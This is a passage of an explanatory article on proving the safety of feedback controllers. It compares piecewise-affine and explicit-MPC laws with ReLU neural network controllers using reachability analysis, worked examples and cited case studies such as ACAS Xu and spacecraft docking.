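# Neural network controllers and piecewise-affine controllers: how structure affects whether safety can be proved

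## What does it take to prove that a feedback controller is safe?

A feedback controller repeatedly measures the state of a machine and applies an action in response. Thermostats, cruise controls and autopilots work this way. Traditionally, an engineer writes the rule that turns a measurement into an action as one or more formulas. A piecewise-affine controller, for example, divides the possible states into regions and applies one simple formula in each. A growing number of designs instead use a neural network, a large function whose parameters are learned in training. The two kinds of controller differ in how easily a computer can prove that the machine will stay safe.

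Spacecraft docking shows why such a proof is desirable. Arora, Lima and Olivares-Mendez (2026), in *Massively GPU Accelerated Reinforcement Learning with Constraints for Autonomous Spacecraft Docking*, trained a network to bring a small refuelling craft up to its client under seventeen operational limits, including a cap on closing speed that depends on range. The controller is a single network of 75,273 parameters, with no second program supervising it. In simulation it docked in 78.7% of attempts and broke the limits a third as often as a conventional linear controller, which docked every time but broke limits on 33.1% of steps. The network still breaks the limits some of the time, and more simulated dockings would only measure how often.

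### The loop

Control engineers call the system being controlled the *plant*. Deshmukh and Sankaranarayanan give two examples in *Formal Techniques for Verification and Testing of Cyber-Physical Systems*: a car whose cruise control must keep a safe distance from the car in front, and a diabetic patient whose automatic insulin pump must keep blood glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dl. The plant's *state*, written x, is the list of numbers that, together with the action u, determines what happens next. For the car, these numbers are positions and speeds. Outside influences, such as the other driver's braking or the patient's meals, belong to the environment, and a safety claim must hold for every environment the model allows.

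The *closed loop* is the plant and controller together, with each one's output feeding into the other. ESA's *Control Systems* describes a satellite whose sensors monitor its pointing direction and send the readings to an onboard computer, which continually adjusts the actuators to keep the pointing error small.

A digital controller evaluates its rule once every *control period* and holds the resulting action constant until the next evaluation. This is called *sample-and-hold* or zero-order hold. The period is 0.1 seconds for the cruise control in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026), which reports on a yearly friendly competition between verification programs. It is one second for ACAS Xu, a system that issues turn advisories to unmanned aircraft on a collision course.

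The plant model x⁺ = f(x, u) gives the state one period later, x⁺, from the current state x and input u. Substituting the controller's rule u = π(x) gives a function of the state alone, g(x) = f(x, π(x)), which *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) calls the closed-loop map. Whether the loop is safe at its sampling instants depends on the states reached by applying g repeatedly.

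A very small loop is enough to show most of the difficulties. Take one state variable and the plant

x⁺ = 1.2x + u.

Left alone, x grows by a fifth at every step. The controller pushes back with u = −x, but its actuator has a limit, so the rule clips u to the interval [−0.5, 0.5]. Between −0.5 and 0.5 the controller therefore applies exactly −x, and outside that range it pushes with full force in the right direction. The safe set is [−2, 2]. Here are two runs, one from the edge of the safe set and one from outside it:

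| Step | Start at 2 | Start at 2.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2.6 |
| 1 | 1.9 | 2.62 |
| 2 | 1.78 | 2.644 |
| 3 | 1.636 | 2.673 |
| 5 | 1.256 | 2.749 |
| 8 | 0.350 | 2.930 |
| 10 | 0.014 | 3.119 |

The first run settles at zero and the second diverges. The dividing point is 2.5, where the strongest push cancels the growth: 1.2 × 2.5 − 0.5 = 2.5. Above 2.5 the push is too weak, and the distance from 2.5 grows by a factor of 1.2 every step.

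### What "safe" can mean

A proof needs a precise statement to prove, called a specification. An *avoid* specification defines a set of unsafe states that the loop must never enter. The cruise-control problem in the competition report is a typical example. The initial positions and speeds lie in given ranges, and the lead car may brake suddenly. For the next five seconds, the gap must stay at or above 10 plus the distance the following car covers in 1.4 seconds.

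A *reach-avoid* specification adds a goal: the loop must enter a goal set within a time limit and stay out of the unsafe set throughout. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, write it as two conditions. With I for the allowed starting states, G for the goal, A(t) for the unsafe states at step t, and T for the last step:

- reach: for every start in I there is some step t ≤ T at which the state lies in G;
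- avoid: at every step t ≤ T, no state that the loop can occupy lies in A(t).

The order of "every" and "some" in the first line matters because it means trajectories from different starting states can reach the goal at different times, so they need not all be in the goal at once.

Both conditions apply only up to T, a *finite horizon*. An *invariance* specification requires the state to remain in a safe region, and its strongest form has no time limit. The usual way to prove this form is to find an *invariant set*, a set of states that the loop never leaves once inside. If g maps every point of a set S back into S, then checking a single step is enough to cover all later steps. If S also contains no unsafe states, the loop is safe forever from any start in S.

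A system can be in a safe state now without being in an invariant set. Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, give the example of a car that has hit nothing yet but is already travelling too fast to stop before the obstacle. The small loop also has such states if we widen its safe set to [−3, 3]. The start at 2.6 is then safe, but the state passes 3 at the ninth step. No other controller could keep it in the safe set, because the actuator is already pushing as hard as it can.

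A safety proof must also cover the time between samples. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed encounters in which each aircraft may fly at up to 1,200 feet per second. They counted a near collision when the horizontal distance fell below 500 feet with no vertical separation, and tested for this once a second to keep the analysis simple. Two aircraft meeting head-on at top speed cross that 1,000-foot-wide zone in about 0.4 seconds, so they can enter and leave it between two tests. Such tests can still show that a system is unsafe, but proving it safe requires checking the states between them. Kresse and colleagues therefore require a certificate to cover the *tube*, which is all the states the plant passes through between one controller update and the next.

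### Why simulation cannot replace a proof

Industrial practice relies mostly on simulation and testing, as Althoff, Frehse and Girard observed in *Set Propagation Techniques for Reachability Analysis* (2021), and its limitation is that nobody can run every scenario. The run from 2 in the table tells us about the start at 2. By symmetry it also tells us about −2. Between them lie infinitely many other starts, and the table alone does not exclude trouble at any of them. (There is none, as it happens, but showing that takes an argument about the whole interval at once.)

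Random test runs can bound how often a controller fails, but they can't rule out failure. If 1.5 million independent runs produce no failure, the usual statistical bound gives 95% confidence that fewer than about two runs in a million fail. This bound applies only to starts drawn in the same way as the test starts.

Bak and Tran measured how easily random simulation can miss failures in ACAS Xu, which uses 45 small neural networks to compress a very large table of advisories. They assumed favorable conditions, with perfect sensors, instant obedience to every advisory, and an intruder flying straight at constant speed. For each of two kinds of encounter, they ran 100 batches of 1.5 million random simulations. When both aircraft were at the same altitude, the average batch contained 17.07 near collisions. When the aircraft were still closing vertically, the average was 0.07, or about seven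 near collisions in 150 million runs, so most batches contained none.

By working backwards from the collision states, however, Bak and Tran usually found a genuine failure in under a minute, and some were far from any that sampling had found. In the vertically closing encounters, every simulated failure had an own-aircraft speed of at most 343 feet per second, but the backward search found one at 964. Average performance is no better a guide to safety. In *VESPA* (2026), König, Marton and colleagues tested pole-balancing controllers with near-maximal scores and could not prove any of them safe for 200 steps.

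Simulation is still useful when safety can't be proved. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, by Corso, Moss and colleagues, lists finding failures, finding the most likely failure and estimating the probability of failure as its uses, and notes that many systems are too complex for formal proof. A single unsafe run disproves a claim of safety, but simulation can't prove the claim for a continuum of starting states by completing a finite number of safe runs.

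### Sets of states and three verdicts

A simulation tracks one state at a time, but a proof has to cover all starting states together, so it tracks sets of states. The *reachable set* at a given time contains every state that the closed loop can be in at that time, from any allowed start and under any allowed disturbance. In the small loop, suppose the starting states are [1, 2]. The controller applies −0.5 everywhere in that interval, so after one step the reachable set is exactly [0.7, 1.9]. If no reachable set up to the horizon contains an unsafe state, the avoid specification holds until then. One can also run the calculation backward, from the unsafe states to the starts that lead to them, as Bak and Tran did.

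Exact reachable sets are seldom available. Althoff and colleagues note that for many kinds of system, even some whose rates of change are constant within each region, no algorithm can decide in a finite number of steps whether the system ever reaches a given state. Some of these problems become decidable when the question is limited to a finite time horizon. In practice, verification programs mostly compute an *over-approximation*, a simpler set that is certain to contain the reachable set.

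If an enclosure of the reachable set lies inside the safe set, the step is safe, but an enclosure that extends outside the safe set does not prove the step unsafe. Suppose the safe set is [−2, 2] and the loop starts in [1, 2]. If a crude calculation returns [0.5, 1.95], the true reachable set also lies inside [−2, 2], so the step is safe. If it returns [0.5, 2.1], the result is inconclusive, because the loop may never visit the states between 2 and 2.1, as is the case here.

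Three verdicts are therefore in common use. *Verified* means that even the over-approximation meets the specification. *Falsified* means that someone has found a concrete run that violates it. Everything else is *unknown*. Rounding errors can make a safe run appear to violate the specification, so the procedure in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) recomputes each simulated failure in higher-precision arithmetic before counting it. Not every paper uses all three verdicts. König and colleagues report only "safe" and "unsafe", and they state that their "unsafe" may be inaccurate. Under the three-way convention, some of those cases would be unknown.

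### Why checking the network alone does not settle it

Much of the research on neural network verification concerns whether a network, considered in isolation, gives an acceptable output for every input in some range. This is called *open-loop* verification. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) illustrates it with a robot that must never choose "forward" when an obstacle is directly ahead. Such checks are useful and are the most mature part of the field, but a controller can pass them at every step and still lead to a violation, because small errors compound over a long run.

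The small loop shows that safety depends on the controller and the plant together, so open-loop properties of the controller alone are not enough to prove it. The controller always pushes towards zero, since u is negative whenever x is positive and positive whenever x is negative. This open-loop property holds for every x, but the loop still diverges from 2.6. If only the plant changes, from 1.2x + u to 1.3x + u, the controller keeps the same open-loop properties, but the state starting at 2 moves to 2.1 and leaves the safe set in one step.

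One of the standard open-loop properties for the ACAS Xu networks is that the system advises a turn when an intruder is directly ahead and approaching. Whether the turn prevents a collision depends on how fast the aircraft can turn and on what the system advises in the following seconds. In one of Bak and Tran's counterexamples, the aircraft is already moving clear of the intruder's path when the system advises a turn that takes it back into that path.

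Any such proof uses a model of the plant, and a neural network controller may have been trained on a different model. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) reports that a car controller can behave unsafely when its training simulator departs from the assumptions of the model used in the proof.

### Regions, formulas and neurons

A *polyhedron* is a region with flat sides, the set of points x that satisfy a finite list of linear inequalities Ax ≤ b. A *polytope* is a bounded polyhedron. An *affine map* multiplies by a fixed matrix and adds a fixed vector, x ↦ Mx + c. A *piecewise-affine function* divides its domain into polyhedra and applies one affine map in each. The clipped controller above is an example, with two constant pieces and a sloping one between them.

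A *ReLU neuron* (for "rectified linear unit") computes z, a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, and outputs max(0, z). Li and colleagues use the toy function max(0, 2x − 1) + 3, which equals 3 up to x = 0.5 and 2x + 2 from there on, so it is piecewise affine with two regions. Networks of such neurons are also piecewise affine, whatever their size, so the type of function alone cannot explain why proofs about them are so much harder to find.

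## What is a piecewise-affine controller, and why can it be checked exactly?

A clipped linear rule and a large ReLU network are both piecewise affine, but only the clipped rule comes with a list of its regions. What engineers usually mean by a *piecewise-affine controller* is such a list. Entry i holds a polyhedron and a formula:

if Hᵢx ≤ hᵢ, then u = Kᵢx + cᵢ.

The matrix Kᵢ is the *gain*, which sets how strongly the controller reacts to each state variable, and cᵢ is a constant offset. *On the Synthesis of Piecewise Affine Control Laws* (Bemporad, Heemels and Lazar, 2010) defines piecewise-affine functions this way, with finitely many polyhedra that partition the space. Neighbouring regions may share a side. *Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)* (Vincent and Schwager, 2022) requires only that any overlap between regions have no volume. If two formulas disagree on a shared side, the designer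 must decide which one applies there.

The list for the small loop with the plant x⁺ = 1.2x + u and the clipped rule u = −x has three entries. Substituting each formula for u into the plant gives the last column.

| Region | Controller | Closed loop |
|---|---|---|
| x ≤ −0.5 | u = 0.5 | x⁺ = 1.2x + 0.5 |
| −0.5 ≤ x ≤ 0.5 | u = −x | x⁺ = 0.2x |
| x ≥ 0.5 | u = −0.5 | x⁺ = 1.2x − 0.5 |

### Where the regions come from

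The small loop has three regions because its actuator saturates, and any linear controller whose actuators have limits has regions for the same reason. Each actuator is at its lower limit, at its upper limit or between them, so a controller with m actuators has at most 3ᵐ regions, or 81 for four actuators.

Gain scheduling is another traditional source of piecewise-affine controllers. For example, an engineer tunes one linear controller for low speed and another for high speed, and a schedule switches between them at a threshold. If the thresholds are flat boundaries in the state space, the result is piecewise affine. Schedules that blend the gains gradually are not piecewise affine, because multiplying x by a gain that varies with x produces squared terms.

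Model predictive control (MPC) can produce far longer lists. In each control period, an MPC controller predicts the plant's motion N steps ahead and looks for the input sequence that has the lowest cost and respects all the limits. It applies only the first input, then repeats the calculation in the next period. Ordinarily, the controller solves this optimisation problem on board. *The explicit linear quadratic regulator for constrained systems* (Bemporad and colleagues, 2002) showed that for a linear plant with limits on inputs and states and a quadratic cost, a designer can solve the problem in advance for every state at once. The solution is a piecewise-affine law, and the method is now known as *explicit MPC*.

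### How explicit MPC yields regions and formulas

Take a linear plant x⁺ = Ax + Bu and stack the N planned inputs u₀, u₁, … into one long vector U. Every predicted state is then a linear function of the present state x and of U. Two steps ahead, for instance, the prediction is A²x + ABu₀ + Bu₁. The cost is a weighted sum of squares of the predicted states and inputs, so once these expressions replace the predicted states, the cost is quadratic in U. Apart from terms that do not depend on U, the problem is

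minimise ½UᵀQU + xᵀFᵀU subject to GU ≤ g + Sx.

This is a *quadratic program*, meaning that its objective is quadratic and its constraints are linear. The matrices Q, F, G and S and the vector g follow from the plant, the weights and the limits, so only x changes from one period to the next. If the objective penalizes every input, Q is positive definite and the program has exactly one solution for every x at which the constraints can be met.

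A constraint is *active* if it holds with equality at the solution. Each constraint also has a multiplier, a number that measures how fast the cost would fall if the designer relaxed that constraint. With λ for the vector of multipliers, U solves the program exactly when some λ satisfies these conditions with it:

- QU + Fx + Gᵀλ = 0;
- GU ≤ g + Sx and λ ≥ 0;
- every constraint that is not active has a multiplier of zero.

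The last condition involves a choice for each constraint, and everything becomes simple once we fix those choices. Suppose we guess which constraints are active, and write G′, g′ and S′ for their rows. All other multipliers are zero, so two sets of linear equations remain:

QU + Fx + G′ᵀλ′ = 0 and G′U = g′ + S′x.

Solving the left-hand equation for U and inserting the result into the right-hand one gives

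λ′ = −(G′Q⁻¹G′ᵀ)⁻¹ (g′ + (S′ + G′Q⁻¹F)x),

U = −Q⁻¹(Fx + G′ᵀλ′).

The inverse exists if the rows of G′ are linearly independent. λ′ is a matrix times x plus a constant, so U is too. The controller applies only the first block of U, which is the formula Kx + c.

The guess is correct only for states x where the multipliers λ′ are nonnegative and U satisfies the constraints we assumed to be inactive. Since λ′ and U are affine in x, these conditions are linear inequalities in x, and together they define a polyhedron Hx ≤ h. A different guess gives a different formula and a different polyhedron. There are finitely many constraints, so there are finitely many guesses, and the list of formulas and polyhedra is finite. The law is also continuous, because where two polyhedra share a boundary, both formulas must give the program's unique solution.

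The controller in the small loop is an explicit MPC law with a horizon of one step. It minimizes the cost (1.2x + u)² + 0.2u² over u between −0.5 and 0.5. If neither limit is active, setting the derivative 2.4u + 2.4x to zero gives u = −x, which respects the limits exactly when x lies between −0.5 and 0.5. If the lower limit is active, u = −0.5 and the multiplier is 2.4x − 1.2, which is non-negative exactly when x ≥ 0.5. By symmetry, if the upper limit is active, u = 0.5 and the multiplier is non-negative exactly when x ≤ −0.5. The two limits cannot both be active, so only three of the four combinations of active and inactive limits are possible, and these are the three rows of the table.

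With more constraints, trying every guess would take too long, so software searches for the regions that occur. It must repeatedly check whether a candidate region is empty and which of its inequalities are redundant. It usually does this by solving *linear programs*, which optimise a linear function subject to linear inequalities. Solvers routinely handle very large ones. Bemporad, in *A Multiparametric Quadratic Programming Algorithm with Polyhedral Computations*, uses a least-squares method instead.

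The explicit law gives the same actions as the on-board optimisation, so it keeps all the original's stability and performance properties, as *The explicit solution of model predictive control via multiparametric quadratic programming* points out. On board, the controller only has to find the region that contains x and evaluate that region's formula. Bemporad (2019), in *Explicit Model Predictive Control*, describes the result as a lookup table of linear gains and notes that the designer can compute the maximum number of iterations beforehand.

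Silva and Silvestre (2026), in *Certifiable Explicit Model Predictive Control for Spacecraft Rendezvous under Bounded Disturbances*, computed laws that bring a spacecraft to a target in low Earth orbit from up to two kilometres behind it. The state has six numbers, three for position and three for velocity. To keep the laws small, they left only the first two planned inputs free and set the rest to zero. Predicting 6 steps ahead gave 2,356 regions, 11 steps gave 11,854, and 51 steps gave 131,131. The largest law takes up 10.5 megabytes and needs at most 21 comparisons to find the right formula, because each comparison in its search tree rules out many regions.

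Explicit MPC is not automatically safe, however. Its derivation assumes that the plant behaves exactly as the linear model predicts. The controller also has no formula for states from which no sequence of inputs meets all the constraints, so someone still has to prove that the loop never reaches such a state.

### Checking one step

Suppose the state lies somewhere in a polytope {x : Ex ≤ e}, and the plant is x⁺ = Ax + Bu. In region i the closed loop is x⁺ = (A + BKᵢ)x + Bcᵢ, or Mᵢx + dᵢ for short. The exact reachable set after one step then takes three operations:

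1. Intersect the polytope with each region. This only means putting the inequalities Ex ≤ e and Hᵢx ≤ hᵢ into one list. A linear program detects whether the intersection is empty, and if so the region drops out.
2. Map each remaining piece by x ↦ Mᵢx + dᵢ. The image of a polytope under an affine map is again a polytope.
3. Test each image against the safe set. If the safe set requires aᵀx ≤ b, find the largest value of aᵀ(Mᵢx + dᵢ) over the piece, which is one more linear program, and compare it with b.

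In the small loop, the safe set [−2, 2] splits at −0.5 and 0.5:

- [−2, −0.5] maps to [−1.9, −0.1];
- [−0.5, 0.5] maps to [−0.1, 0.1];
- [0.5, 2] maps to [0.1, 1.9].

The union is [−1.9, 1.9], which lies inside [−2, 2]. The safe set is therefore invariant, so the loop is safe from every starting state in it.

Splitting by region makes the answer exact. Within each region, u is a known affine function of x, so the calculation pairs each state with the action the controller takes there. A cruder calculation that used only the ranges x ∈ [−2, 2] and u ∈ [−0.5, 0.5] would enclose 1.2x + u in [−2.9, 2.9] and prove nothing. It would include the case where the controller pushes outwards at x = 2, which the real controller never does.

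An exact check also leaves no "unknown" verdicts. If the largest value of aᵀ(Mᵢx + dᵢ) is at most b for every inequality and every piece, the step is safe. If it exceeds b, the solver also returns the x that attains it, and that x is an allowed start from which the loop leaves the safe set. (Solvers round their arithmetic, so careful implementations keep a small margin.)

The check stays exact under several extensions. If a disturbance w from a known polytope is added to the next state, the check solves another linear program to find the worst case of aᵀw and adds it to the worst case of the undisturbed step. If the plant is also piecewise affine, the check intersects the controller's regions with the plant's. The number of combined regions is at most the number of controller regions times the number of plant regions.

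Many engineering systems can be modelled as piecewise-affine plants. A robot arm that touches a table follows one set of equations before contact and another after it, and a heater with a thermostat switches between on and off. The thesis *Learning-based control under constraints* (He, 2026) uses piecewise-affine models both for switching systems like these and to approximate nonlinear ones. Bemporad, Heemels and De Schutter (2002) recall in *On Hybrid Systems and Closed-Loop MPC Systems* that piecewise-affine systems are equivalent, in some cases under extra assumptions, to four other classes of model that combine continuous motion with switching.

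The same method also works backwards, and Vincent and Schwager give both directions. An affine map Cx + d sends a state x into the polyhedron {y : Ay ≤ b} exactly when A(Cx + d) ≤ b, which is again a list of linear inequalities in x. The backward calculation is easier because it doesn't need an inverse of C. The forward calculation can use the inverse if one exists, but otherwise a program must project a higher-dimensional polyhedron, which takes more work.

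With the wider safe set [−3, 3], the small loop leaves the set on the next step if 1.2x − 0.5 > 3, which means x is above about 2.917. Working backward, the thresholds for leaving within two and three steps are about 2.847 and 2.789, and they approach 2.5 as the number of steps grows. This calculation finds the point that separates the two earlier simulated runs, without any further simulation.

### How the number of pieces grows

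One can cover T steps by repeating the one-step calculation on every piece from the previous step. If the closed loop has p regions, each piece can split into up to p new ones at each step, so there can be up to pᵀ pieces after T steps. For three regions and ten steps, the bound is 3¹⁰ = 59,049.

The true number is often much smaller because most sequences of regions never occur. In the small loop, a state that starts between 0.5 and 2 spends at most eight steps in the right-hand region, then moves to the middle region and stays there. A state that starts between −2 and −0.5 does the same from the left-hand region. Apart from the boundary points, the starting states in [−2, 2] follow only 17 of the 59,049 possible sequences in ten steps.

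*Hybrid zonotopes* (Bird, Pangborn and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar case in two dimensions. A line divides the system's state space into two regions, each with an equilibrium point. Over 15 steps there are 2¹⁵ = 32,768 possible sequences of regions. The set of states crosses the line only once, at the third step, and from then on one part stays on the left and the other on the right, so only two sequences have non-empty pieces.

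More complicated systems do branch heavily. Bird and colleagues also modelled a building with twelve rooms and four thermostats, each of which turns a heater on below 22°C and off above 24°C. After 100 steps, their exact reachable set consisted of 410,605 non-empty polytopes. For comparison, they ran a method that keeps an explicit list of pieces, and stopped it at step 86 after 20 hours. That method had fewer than 410,605 pieces to track, because it splits the set only where a heater changes state.

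Vincent and Schwager's figures fall in between. They trained a small network to imitate an oscillator and found that it had 248 regions. Ten steps could in principle produce about 10²⁴ regions, but produced 33,946. Because the learned map was continuously invertible, the set of states leading into a connected target set had to be connected too. Their program could therefore move from each region to its neighbours and stop at the edge of that set. It visited 2,735 regions and took one minute instead of sixteen.

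Some methods keep the number of pieces down by giving up exactness. *Reachable Set Estimation and Safety Verification for Piecewise Linear Systems* (2018) starts from an exact algorithm for piecewise-linear plants with ReLU controllers. It then replaces the union of polytopes, which takes too much computation over long intervals, with an over-approximation: the union's *convex hull*, the smallest convex set that contains all the polytopes. In the two-region example of Bird and colleagues, the reachable set after 15 steps lies close to the two points of rest, but its hull also includes everything between them. If the unsafe states lay halfway between those points, the exact set would prove the system safe at that step, but the hull would be inconclusive.

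### Proofs that do not list the pieces

An exact method can represent all the pieces without listing each one. The *hybrid zonotopes* of Bird and colleagues use two kinds of variable to describe a union of polytopes. Continuous variables range from −1 to 1, while *binary* variables here equal either −1 or 1. For example, the set [−2, −1] ∪ [1, 2] consists of all numbers 1.5b + 0.5s, where b is binary and s is continuous. Each combination of binary values selects one polytope, so N binary variables can describe up to 2ᴺ polytopes.

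For the twelve-room building, the set could be described with 3,712 continuous and 1,200 binary variables. The size of this description grows in proportion to the number of steps. The program built it in under four seconds, but finding which combinations of binary values gave non-empty sets took another 50 minutes. Checking whether such a set meets an unsafe region requires solving a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), a linear program in which some variables may take only whole-number values. The description takes little memory to store, but in the worst case the time to solve the MILP grows exponentially with the number of binary variables, although good solvers discard many combinations at once.

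Silva and Silvestre used this technique to prove their spacecraft controller safe. They chose the version that predicts 11 steps ahead, with 11,854 regions and a control period of 303 seconds. Listing every possible sequence of regions over four steps could take up to 2 × 10¹⁶ entries, so they encoded the optimality conditions of the quadratic program directly, without using the regions. Each constraint is either active or has a multiplier of zero, so the encoding needs only one binary variable per constraint and step.

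The starting set covered distances from 1,400 to 2,000 metres behind the target and a range of heights and velocities. A target set was chosen around the docking point. Inside it the controller applies a single formula, and once the state enters the set, it never leaves. At each step the solver searched for a reachable state outside this set. It found such states at the early steps, but at the fourth it proved that none existed. From then on the controller reduces to one matrix multiplication, and the constraints hold for all later steps too.

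This is a strong result for a six-dimensional system with thousands of regions, but it covers only the control instants, about five minutes apart, and not the motion between them.

### When the plant is nonlinear

Real orbital motion is not linear either, so the plant is x⁺ = f(x, u) with a nonlinear f. The controller still adds no error, because u equals Kᵢx + cᵢ exactly in region i. But f(x, Kᵢx + cᵢ) can map a polytope to a set with curved sides, which the verifier has to enclose in a new polytope. From that step on, the computed reachable sets are over-approximations.

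A common way to do this is to split f into an affine part and a remainder, bound the remainder, and treat it as a disturbance. Suppose the plant in the small loop is really x⁺ = 1.2x + u − 0.01x³. On [−2, 2] the cubic term has magnitude at most 0.08. Widening the exact image [−1.9, 1.9] by 0.08 on each side gives [−1.98, 1.98], which is still inside the safe set, so the proof still holds.

With a coefficient of 0.02 instead of 0.01, the bound is 0.16, the enclosure becomes [−2.06, 2.06], and the verdict is now "unknown". The loop is actually safer than before, because the cubic term pulls the state inwards and the true image is [−1.74, 1.74], but the enclosure also allows for a term that pushes the state outwards. A finer split of the interval, or a better affine approximation on each part, would restore the proof but would require more pieces.

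Silva and Silvestre treated orbital motion as a linear model plus a bounded disturbance. To find the bound, they took a grid of states, advanced each one by a control period with both the linear model and a detailed nonlinear simulation, and recorded the largest difference in each coordinate. They added a 25% margin and, for the proof, multiplied the result by five. The final bound allowed position errors of 10 to 16 metres per step, compared with a docking box that extends 20 metres either way. The proof still succeeded, but the loop needed six steps instead of four to reach the region where the controller is a single formula.

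The exact part of this proof relies on a disturbance bound measured at grid points. The error could be larger between those points, although the fivefold allowance makes that unlikely to matter. A rigorous proof about the nonlinear plant would need a bound that holds over the whole set of states.

### Computing the safe and unsafe regions

The calculations so far give a yes-or-no answer for a given set of starts, but it would often be more useful to know which starts are safe. Sadraddini, Shen and Bastani (2019), in *Polytopic Trees for Verification of Learning-Based Controllers*, developed an algorithm that divides up the state space to identify them. It requires a piecewise-affine plant without disturbances and a piecewise-affine controller, which may be a ReLU network or a *decision tree* (a series of yes-or-no tests on the state that ends in an action or an affine formula). The specification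 is reach-avoid with no fixed time limit. A start is safe if the loop reaches the goal without leaving a set of allowed states, and unsafe if it leaves that set.

The algorithm starts with the goal as the only known safe region and proceeds as follows:

1. Pick a random state that has no label yet and simulate the loop from it.
2. Stop when the simulation enters a polytope already known to be safe or unsafe, or leaves the allowed set.
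3. Note which region the loop was in at each step, and hence which affine formula it followed.
4. Look for a sequence of polytopes around the simulated states such that each lies in a single region, each maps onto the next, and the last lies inside the known polytope or outside the allowed set.
5. Give every polytope in the sequence the same label as the place where the run ended.

Because the region at each step is fixed, every condition in the fourth operation is linear, and a single linear program finds the whole sequence of polytopes, with an objective that favours large ones. This turns one simulated run, which by itself covers a negligible part of the state space, into a proof about a set of states around it. Each new polytope also gives later simulations another labelled set to reach, so the labelled sets grow like trees, the safe ones outwards from the goal and the unsafe ones inwards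 from the boundary.

Suppose the goal in the small loop is [−0.1, 0.1] and the allowed set is [−3, 3]. A run from 1 goes to 0.7, 0.34 and then 0.068, reaching the goal after using the right-hand formula twice and the middle one once. Solving the inequalities by hand shows that every run that starts between 0.833 and 1.111 follows the same formulas into the goal, so the algorithm could label that whole interval safe after one simulation. A run from 2.6 leaves the allowed set at the ninth step, as does every run that starts between about 2.597 and 2.616.

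A state that starts at exactly 2.5 never moves, so it fits neither label. Sadraddini and colleagues allow for such states, which neither reach the goal nor leave the allowed set. The algorithm ignores any run that is still undecided after a preset number of steps.

Whenever the algorithm stops, the labels it has assigned so far are correct. If it keeps running, the probability that it labels any given safe or unsafe state tends to one. This second guarantee assumes that the linear program keeps finding polytopes of at least some minimum volume. Sadraddini and colleagues observed this in practice but did not prove it for their choice of objective.

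The method was tested on an inverted pendulum next to a springy wall. The state has two dimensions, the pendulum's angle and its rate of change, and the motion follows one affine formula away from the wall and another in contact with it. The controller may bounce the pendulum off the wall to bring it back towards upright. The goal was to reach a box around the upright position from which a conventional linear controller was already known to balance the pendulum.

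Decision trees of several depths behaved similarly, though the smallest, with depth two, had a somewhat larger unsafe region. All of them handled contact with the wall well because a constant torque is enough there. They did badly at negative angles with low speed, where the pendulum needs finer control than a few constant torques can provide.

The neural networks in the test had only a few neurons per layer. Sadraddini and colleagues could not train networks that small by trial and error, so they trained them to copy a model-based controller, which they did poorly. The algorithm still showed how they failed. In one case, it found a thin unsafe strip inside a large safe region, at angles between 0.05 and 0.10, so a tiny change in the starting state could turn a success into a failure. In another, it left a patch of states unlabelled, and on inspection the pendulum there kept bouncing off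 the wall without leaving the allowed set or reaching the goal.

These maps give more information than a single verdict would, but they come from one two-dimensional example. The algorithm also only approximates the motion between control instants, by stretching each polytope along the direction of travel. This covers most of the motion but does not strictly enclose it.

The more basic limit is the size of the regions. Each linear program took less than 0.1 seconds on average, even for the largest network tested, but every polytope must fit inside one region of the closed loop. A decision tree has one region per leaf, so its regions tend to be few and large. Neural networks often have very many small regions, and the algorithm then needs a large number of samples to cover the same area. The decision trees tested were copies of a larger neural network that performed well but was too big for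 the algorithm to verify.

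## If a ReLU network is also piecewise affine, why is it harder to verify?

Two ReLU neurons are enough to compute the clipped controller of the small loop:

u = 0.5 − ReLU(x + 0.5) + ReLU(x − 0.5),

where ReLU(z) stands for max(0, z). Below −0.5 both neurons output zero, so u = 0.5. Between −0.5 and 0.5 only ReLU(x + 0.5) is positive, and subtracting it from 0.5 leaves −x. Above 0.5 both are positive, the two x terms cancel, and u = −0.5. These are the three rows of the earlier table, so the proof that [−2, 2] is invariant applies to this network unchanged.

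*Understanding Deep Neural Networks with Rectified Linear Units* (2016) proves that every ReLU network computes a continuous piecewise-affine function, and that every such function can be computed by a ReLU network. The first half holds because sums and compositions of continuous piecewise-affine functions are also continuous and piecewise affine. The converse holds because any continuous piecewise-affine function of n variables can be written as a sum of terms, each of which is plus or minus the largest of at most n + 1 affine functions. A network can compute the larger of two numbers, since max(a, b) = b + ReLU(a − b), so it can find the largest of n + 1 numbers by repeatedly comparing them in pairs and keeping the larger of each pair, with one round per layer. A depth of ⌈log₂(n + 1)⌉ + 1 layers is therefore enough, which is four layers for a plant with four state variables. The theorem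 gives no tight bound on the number of neurons.

A ReLU network is continuous, so it cannot represent a gain schedule that jumps from one formula to another at a threshold, although a network with a very steep slope can approximate the jump. Explicit MPC laws are continuous, so each is also a ReLU network, including the law with 131,131 regions for the docking spacecraft.

Any difference in difficulty must therefore come from how the controller is written down. A list gives the verifier the polyhedra and formulas directly, whereas a network gives it only the weights, which determine the regions without listing them.

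For any single state, the weights give up their region easily. Take a network with one hidden layer, u = W₂ max(0, W₁x + b₁) + b₂, and run it at some state x. Each neuron is either on (positive) or off (zero), and the full record of which are on is the *activation pattern*. Let D be the diagonal matrix with a 1 for each neuron that is on and a 0 for each that is off. Every state with the same pattern then gets

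u = W₂D(W₁x + b₁) + b₂,

so the gain is K = W₂DW₁ and the offset is c = W₂Db₁ + b₂. The region itself is the set of states at which the "on" neurons have non-negative inputs and the "off" neurons have non-positive ones, which is one linear inequality per neuron. Deeper networks need the same calculation once per layer. A verifier can thus produce the table row for any state it chooses at little more than the cost of running the network. It is much harder to be sure that no rows are missing.

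### How many regions there can be

A network with N neurons has 2ᴺ conceivable activation patterns, or about 3 × 10¹⁵⁰ for 500 neurons, but most of them are geometrically impossible. In the two-neuron network above, for example, ReLU(x + 0.5) is on whenever ReLU(x − 0.5) is on, so only three of the four patterns occur.

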